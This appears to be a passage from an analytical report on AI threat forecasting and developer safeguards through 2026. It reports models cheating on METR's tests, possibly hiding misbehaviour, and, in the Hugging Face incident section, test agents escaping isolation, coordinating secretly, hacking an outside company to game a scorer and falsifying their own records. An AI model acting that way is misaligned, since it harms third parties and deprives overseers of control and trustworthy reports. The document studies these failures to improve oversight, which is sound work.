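| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. The safety-margin example allowed one doubling for measurement error, and with a seven-month doubling time its whole margin was a factor of 24. In the middle row, the top of the interval is almost 900 times the bottom. A developer that wanted a margin large enough to cover that interval would have to treat nearly every threat as imminent. METR's range for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five.

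The best way to count cheating depends on the threat. For automated AI research, cheating should probably count as failure, because a fake solution does not advance research. However, the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. For cyberattacks, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test software is close to the dangerous skill.

Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos on METR's standard method, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Its own measurement had failed, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but someone who relies on the trend will miss a model that breaks from it.

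Sol misbehaved openly, which gave METR some reassurance that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to hide their misbehavior. A clean test result could therefore mean that a model is better behaved or that it is better at avoiding detection.

### Why tests overestimate the danger

A model's performance on written tests may not predict how much it helps novices in a laboratory. Experts usually write the questions, using the right technical terms, and can tell when an answer is wrong, but a novice may not know what to ask and may miss mistakes. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

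A written plan's score doesn't measure its chance of success. Everyone in Anthropic's trial made critical errors, including the people who had Opus 4, and one such error can be enough to stop an attack.

Even a laboratory trial leaves out obstacles. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory, so nobody had to set one up or buy dangerous materials. Participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and the DNA work was simpler than it would be in practice. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) similarly notes that information alone may not provide access to laboratories and materials. It therefore recommends that developers use the threshold Forum members share, significant help for non-experts, mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed definition, so an uplift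 of 1.4 times might or might not count.

Some of the trial's restrictions made the work harder than it would be for a real attacker. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had eight weeks, whereas the novice in Karnofsky's threat model has six months. It is therefore unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the danger overall.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of test, because one result is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testers who find no danger should also report how large an effect they could have missed, as Hong and colleagues did. Their results make a fivefold uplift on a typical task very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but do not rule out a doubling.

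## How accurate expert judgements of credibility have been

Developers and governments rely on expert judgement when tests can't show how close a threat is, and near-term scoping depends on it heavily. Researchers can now compare many of these judgements with what happened. Forecasters mostly expected AI to pass tests later than it did, but they expected it to be more useful in a laboratory than it was.

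### The virology test

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent. The institute then asked how this would change if AI gained certain abilities. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 percent if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment.

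*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A threat model that relied on this forecast and covered only the next five years would have left out the capability just as it arrived.

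Forecasters may also have started from a wrong view of what existing models could do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the test, and some forecasters may not have known this.

The experts' conditional forecasts imply that the early result should have multiplied their estimate of the risk by five. But a conditional forecast does not measure cause and effect, a flaw that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates with elections and the economy. An expert who imagines AI matching virologists by early 2026 may also imagine faster progress in everything else, and raise the estimate for that reason.

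A later survey suggests that the fivefold increase was too large, or that forecasters had not taken in the news. After o3 passed the test, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly wider class of outbreaks in 2028. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that their median forecast was still 0.3 percent. The two panels were different, so the comparison is rough.

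### The laboratory trial

The later survey was mainly meant to predict the results of the trial in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks. The forecasters answered before they knew the results.

| | Complete all three tasks with the internet only | Complete all three tasks with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
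| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was small, and the true success rate with AI could be as high as about 13 percent, going by the AI group's results alone. The superforecasters' estimates were close for the internet-only group and somewhat too high for the group with AI, while the virologists' estimates were much too high for both. The virologists know the techniques well and may have forgotten how hard they are to learn.

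When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They now expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Forecasters who have just seen a low number may stay too close to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this tendency, called anchoring, among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with question wording and the choice of experts.

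Biology experts underestimated AI's ability to answer virologists' questions, which they thought was five years away, but greatly overestimated how much the answers would help novices.

### Tests that fell early

The institute has a longer record from a tournament it held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

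| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise would prove little. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though all four depended on the same general progress in AI.

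Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50, so the forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The institute's newer panel made the same mistake about AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

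That result is imprecise. The problems change over time, so models may score lower on later sets, although the institute will count the answer as at least 33 percent. A commenter on the post says the set had only 15 problems, which means GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 58 percent. The forecast was probably too low, but we can't tell by how much from this result alone.

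In April and May 2026, the institute asked experts about METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview during the survey. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above the Mythos result, or about ten months of growth even at the slower pace of one doubling every seven months. Most of the experts must have expected progress to slow sharply, or answered without the new result in mind.

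Mathematics surprised forecasters even more. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous problem with a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. The institute's panel was more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

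Todd finds that AI company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though only slightly. Advances they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months. This is awkward for threat modellers because these leaders also gain the most from making AI sound powerful. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

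### Forecasts that ran ahead

The best-documented forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75 percent, and in October Todd cited a range of 70 to 90 percent. A development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about eighteen months at 65 percent of its pace, or sixteen at 75 percent.

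The grade combines quite different results. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. Progress on METR's time horizons was 104 percent as fast as the scenario's model predicted, but only 66 percent as fast as the published graph showed, because the graph contained an error.

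A critic could accept all these grades and still reject the measure they rely on. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that new data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implies. He uses little if any data from Anthropic, where METR found that the pace of model improvement had roughly doubled. Both findings may be right, because a company can improve its models quickly while they still struggle with messy work.

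Forecasters have also changed direction repeatedly. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028. The next year, Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that Opus 4.5 had significantly exceeded expectations, and that Opus 4.6 had then exceeded the revised ones. During 2025, the *AI 2027* team changed its forecasts to later dates. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported a shift to slightly earlier dates, and the team published another update after METR's report on Anthropic. A developer whose threat list followed these forecasts could have dropped automated research in late 2025 and restored it a few months later, losing time on safeguards in between.

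### Does AI still have reliable limits?

Karnofsky (2025) argued in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limitations it used to have. Until about a decade ago, anyone could name simple things that computers did badly, such as recognizing objects in photos. By January 2025, it was hard to name a task done on a computer that AI would still fail at years later. An AI nearly matched human experts on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, within four months of its introduction. An economics professor bet in early 2023 that no AI would reliably get an A on his exam before 2029, and conceded three months later.

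The forecasting record since then mostly supports Karnofsky. He cited FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, on which the best models' scores had risen from 2 to about 25 percent. By September 2026 the best score was 94 percent, according to Todd. Even the disappointing SWE-bench results were higher than the scores of just over 50 percent that Karnofsky reported.

Karnofsky limited the claim to digital work, so the laboratory trial does not contradict it. But the trial shows that a threat can depend on other kinds of limits, such as a novice's lack of manual skill, which may last much longer. He also warned that researchers tend to design tests that are neither too easy nor out of reach for current models. Models are likely to pass such tests soon, so a record based on them will exaggerate how quickly AI overcomes its limits in general.

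A threat modeller who excludes a threat because models cannot do the digital work it requires should therefore set a date to check again. The interval can be longer if the obstacle is physical, provided that nobody expects AI to help people get around it.

### Scoring capabilities and scoring catastrophes

Forecasts of catastrophe, unlike most forecasts of capabilities, can almost never be checked within a few years. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a large epidemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent. The first estimate implies a 97 percent chance of ten years without one, and the second implies an 86 percent chance. Ten years without a large epidemic would therefore favour the first estimate by only about 1.1 to 1. Even fifty such years would favour it by less than two to one, and AI would have changed completely by then.

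Without scores, opinions can stay very far apart. In another project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 percent.

In the 2022 tournament, the institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks. The superforecasters' record was poor on AI tests and better on the laboratory trial, but neither result is much of a reason to accept or reject their low estimates of catastrophe.

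The benchmark record justifies moving the expected date of a capability earlier, but not raising the estimate of harm in proportion, because harm also depends on other steps. A threat modeller has to correct the estimate for each step using evidence about that step. In an invented example, a modeller gives a capability a 20 percent chance of arriving within two years and an attacker who has it a 5 percent chance of success, for a combined risk of 1 percent. Correcting the first figure to 60 percent raises the risk to 3 percent. If the modeller also overestimated how much AI helps attackers, by the same factor of five as the forecasters who predicted 27 percent in the laboratory trial, the second figure falls to 1 percent and the combined risk to 0.6 percent.

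Some harms are common enough to provide such evidence. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes questions about losses from cybercrime and smaller-scale harm caused by AI, as well as catastrophe. Answers to the questions about smaller harms will show whether forecasters can predict how capabilities lead to damage, though a good record of forecasting fraud would be only partial evidence that they can forecast pandemics.

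### Planning to an early percentile

A developer that prepares for the median forecast date has, according to the forecasters, an even chance of being late. It can instead plan for an earlier percentile, such as the date by which forecasters give the capability a 10 percent chance of having arrived. In the 2026 panel, the median expert's central date for artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, was 2050. The same expert gave a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier, so planning for the 25th percentile instead of the median brings the date forward by eleven years.

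How early the percentile should be depends on what it costs to be early or late. Let *a* be the yearly cost of having a safeguard before anyone needs it, and *b* the yearly cost of needing it before it is ready. Delaying the safeguard a little saves *a* if the capability has not arrived and costs *b* if it has. The two balance at the date when the chance that the capability has arrived equals

a / (a + b)

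Planning to the median is therefore right only if being late is no worse than being early. If being late is nine times as bad, the developer should plan to the 10th percentile and start building the safeguard early enough to finish it by that date.

As a rough illustration, the median expert in the 2025 biology study put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4 percent if there were also protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders. If an epidemic did $100 billion of harm, that reduction would be worth $0.85 billion a year. If the safeguards cost $0.1 billion a year, the formula gives roughly the 10th percentile. If the experts overstated the reduction fivefold, it gives the 37th. How early to prepare therefore depends partly on an estimate of harm whose accuracy nobody can check.

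The percentile also has to come from a realistic spread of dates. In the 2022 tournament, a planner who used the experts' 10th percentile would have been ready for three of the four AI results, and one who used their 5th percentile would have been ready for all four. The superforecasters' 10th percentile would have covered only one result, and their 5th percentile would have covered three. A developer whose forecasters have been overconfident should therefore choose a lower percentile than the formula gives.

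It should also take the percentile from the whole panel's combined forecast rather than from a typical member's. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the panel's spread is about 1.4 times that of a typical member. So if a typical member's 10th percentile falls five years before the median, the panel's falls about seven years before.

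Extending the current trend gives a useful second date, since individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than that method. If the trend's date falls well before the panel's, the developer should at least start designing the safeguard.

Early planning dates can also damage trust if people mistake them for predictions. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that after the *AI 2027* timeline was pushed back in 2025, a White House adviser publicly complained, taking the delay as proof that national policy rested on a fantasy. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing the probability with the date, so that readers do not take "a 10 percent chance by 2028" to mean "2028".

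The plan also has to work if the capability does not arrive by the early date. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A safeguard therefore needs a budget for years of maintenance and updates after it is ready, because the forecasters' own figures give a 90% chance that the capability will arrive after the 10th-percentile date used for planning.

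## What happened when models passed the assumed limits, 2025 to 2026

A forecast gives a developer a date to plan for, but once a model exists, the developer must decide whether the old assumptions still hold. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this decision several times between May 2025 and November 2026.

| Case | What the developer had assumed | Warning | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Its models gave novices too little help with weapons to need stronger protections | About three months | Stronger protections from release |
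| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Its models were below "High" in biology | About a month | Safeguards for a "High" model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Its models were below "High" in cybersecurity | About two months | Safeguards for a "High" model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It could offer a new model to everyone | Several months of rising cyber scores | Access for selected companies only |
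| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Models under test could not reach the internet or each other | At least six weeks | Training pauses and much wider monitoring |
| Astra, August 2026 | Its models were below "Critical" in cybersecurity | A few days | Paused work, stricter controls, limited access |
| Training incident, September 2026 | Its strengthened isolation would hold | The July incident | An 11-day halt |

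### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of protections, because the results of its weapons-planning trial were too close to the limit to rule out the danger. Anthropic had anticipated this in February, three months earlier.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT agent "High" in biology. ChatGPT agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and "High" is the lower of the two thresholds in OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its models were approaching that threshold in June 2025, when the company described the extra safeguards, testing and security it was preparing.

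By 10 December 2025, OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg brief. Its models' success rate on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 to 76 percent in three months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI did not treat any model as High in cybersecurity until it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026.

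These decisions show that a company can act before it has proof of danger, but not that the danger was real. No attack would follow if a model was harmless, or if it was dangerous but the safeguards worked. For the two biology decisions, the best outside evidence is the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, which found little benefit to novices, so those safeguards may well have come early. The cybersecurity rating looks better founded, because five months later OpenAI's own models broke into a real company.

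### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to do this with a new model.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped cyber operations from its voluntary policy, so the policy's list of thresholds did not include the threat that made the company hold back a model. The omission matters even though Anthropic acted anyway, because outsiders could not have used the policy to predict the decision, and nothing in the list commits Anthropic to making the same decision next time.

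Restricting access is useful after a sudden capability gain because it requires no new technology. A developer can do it on the day it finds that a model has beaten the trend, as Mythos Preview did on the UK institute's cyber tests. The restriction gives defenders time only until someone else has a similar model. OpenAI was already preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners that week, and its GPT-5.5 also beat the trend.

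OpenAI's later GPT-6 Cyber gives an idea of what defenders could do with that time. The company released it to a few vetted customers on 5 November. According to OpenAI, as reported by the broadcaster CNA, its researchers had already used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that the browser's maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model had also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, and OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. An attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws, so the head start helps only if volunteers and companies can install the fixes before such models spread.

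### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

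About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code.

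#### What OpenAI had assumed

OpenAI had assumed that its agents could not reach the internet or each other. The agents had no direct connection, but they could install software through a shared internal service that had one. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that it had balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time".

OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, its most advanced training runs and its staff's use of its best models. It later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The ExploitGym tests were among the unmonitored runs.

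#### The warnings

Axios wrote in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The table is based on OpenAI's own account.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the software service and failed | It reports no response |
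| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and around this time an internal team saw an agent doing so and using the message board | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test run that was using the service to pass messages | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents overloaded the service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control | It blocked the known routes, removed the shared credential and resumed testing |
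| 8 to 9 July | Agents found new ways to communicate and reach the internet | It did not notice |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI had about 46 days between the sightings in late May and the start of the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own part in it.

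#### Capability, scope or ordinary security

The models' capability made the attack possible, but OpenAI had anticipated much of it. In December it had warned that upcoming models might help with complex intrusions and develop attacks on unknown flaws. It built safeguards against customers misusing that ability, but did not apply them to all of its own tests.

OpenAI had much less reason to expect the cooperation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists what she got wrong before she helped METR investigate. She had assumed a few agents had escaped separately. She did not expect agents to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something, or to work on falsifying their own records. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of the commands an agent had run, though all the examples METR saw were small.

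Testing a few agents at a time is a poor way to discover this kind of behaviour. To take an invented rate, suppose one agent in 10,000 would leave a message for others to find. A test of 100 agents would have a 1 percent chance of seeing it. With 20,000 agents the chance is 86 percent, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands. One message can be enough to start a board that hundreds of other agents then use.

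The biggest mistake was that OpenAI ran the tests without the instructions and supporting software it gives its customers' models. In later experiments, it found that these safeguards can make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the test continue.

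In the lead-time formula, OpenAI needed almost no time to build these protections because it already had most of them. It was late because it had not treated its own tests as a possible source of serious harm.

Ordinary security failures, which a human intruder could also have exploited, explain much of the rest. Many agents shared one credential, and METR notes that the software service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. On 19 July, agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems using a Linux flaw that was already public.

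Still, better security might only have delayed the attack. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers argue that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The events of early July support them. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another. Agents with an unsolvable task and plenty of time looked for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had not dealt with that. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from this unsolved group.

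#### An attack with nothing to gain

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find the answers online. METR concluded instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

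Threat modelers usually ask what an actor wants and would gain. Someone who asked this about ExploitGym might have guarded the answer files, or decided that no agent had a reason to attack an outside company. An assessor also has to consider what AI agents might do because of a mistaken belief about their task.

Cotra is much more alarmed. In her personal view, the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within another six months. The jump in scale and cooperation is real, but nobody has a way to measure "halfway" to a takeover. These agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that they could easily have hidden if that had been their aim, which is a good reason to watch for hiding now.

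#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

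This monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers. That substantial cost makes the earlier decision to monitor only the riskiest work easier to understand, but the decision relied on a mistaken judgment about which work was riskiest.

### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, a model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

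OpenAI had first published its framework in December 2023, long before any model came near this level, and that early work let it respond quickly. The worrying test results arrived over a few days, OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August, and by the next day it was pausing any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. If the framework had covered only what models could do in 2023, OpenAI's staff would have had no agreed point at which to act.

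The stricter protections were not ready, however, and the pause gave OpenAI more time to prepare them. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting for them. Six months had passed since OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. If it had started building the next safeguards then and needed a year, it would have finished six months late.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had a perfect score on one test of developing attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system. This is the clearest case of a precaution taken before the proof, which came 25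 days later.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and initially limited its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two results supported the decision. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did.

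The first result means about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI also had to rely on separate filters and monitoring. The second shows progress on a failure OpenAI already knew about, but is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were good enough.

### The September incident and the move to safety cases

On 20 September, a research model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account.

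In August, OpenAI had described new controls meant to keep one compromised component from opening a path to the internet. In its report on the July incident, it had also warned that agents might find and use a single misconfiguration in an otherwise secure system. The September incident was mainly a security failure, because OpenAI had already identified the threat and a control failed anyway. The company responded far more strongly than it had in June, when staff let a suspicious test continue.

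On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks that aviation and nuclear companies use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

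Under the proposal, a developer needs a satisfactory safety case before it continues training, whereas a threshold lets training continue until a test gives cause for alarm. This would have been useful in July, when the danger came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But someone still has to think of the threats that the safety case must address. A safety case written in June that assumed the test environment was isolated would not have covered what happened.

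OpenAI then looked for such gaps by having its own models attack its defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes agents that escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between supposedly isolated tasks. It is much better to learn this in a deliberate exercise, but the findings suggest that the isolation was still imperfect three months after the Hugging Face incident.

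OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting system. Frontier models now train without a live internet connection, which is close to what a commenter on Cotra's post had suggested when he asked why OpenAI didn't just unplug the machines. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, using a control built into the systems that run the models. That is an improvement, but slow controls were not the main problem in the summer, because on 27 June staff knew which test had caused the alert and decided not to stop it.

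The isolation also ends when OpenAI's staff start using a model in their own work. They can give it access to the wider internet, company messages and code, and OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

At the end of November, OpenAI called on other leading developers to adopt common rules, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, beginning with proof that they can monitor the model well enough. OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A shared scale would make it harder for each company to set its own thresholds conveniently high. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same score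 could differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

### Cases that favour restraint

Dangerous capabilities have arrived at different paces. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached its threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons, 16 months after the company activated its protections against simpler weapons misuse. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models went from High to possibly Critical in six months. The comparison is rough because the two companies define their thresholds differently, but it is a good reason not to apply one capability's growth rate to every threat. Anthropic had grounds to keep testing for novel weapons without yet adopting the safeguards that the higher threshold would require.

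The harms that developers fear most have not occurred either. No publicly known attack with an AI-assisted weapon has caused mass deaths. The Hugging Face incident was serious, but its damage was far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, began replacing the stolen credentials and told the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. People who prefer resilience to restrictions can fairly cite this response as evidence for their view. Some agents read the message board, concluded that the attack was wrong and declined to join.

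A year without incidents offers little reassurance about engineered epidemics, which hardly anybody expected so soon. It would offer more about cyberattacks, which are attempted often, but there were incidents in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed its own, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

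Precautions can also do harm. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work at first, including by people defending computer systems. If attackers get a similar model elsewhere in the meantime, those defenders will be worse off than if OpenAI had given them full access.

### What these cases cannot show

These few cases come from two companies, which also supplied most of the evidence. METR's investigation is the main exception, and it was narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at one week in July. Their remit excluded the warnings from May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. They had so many transcripts that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it considered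 the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

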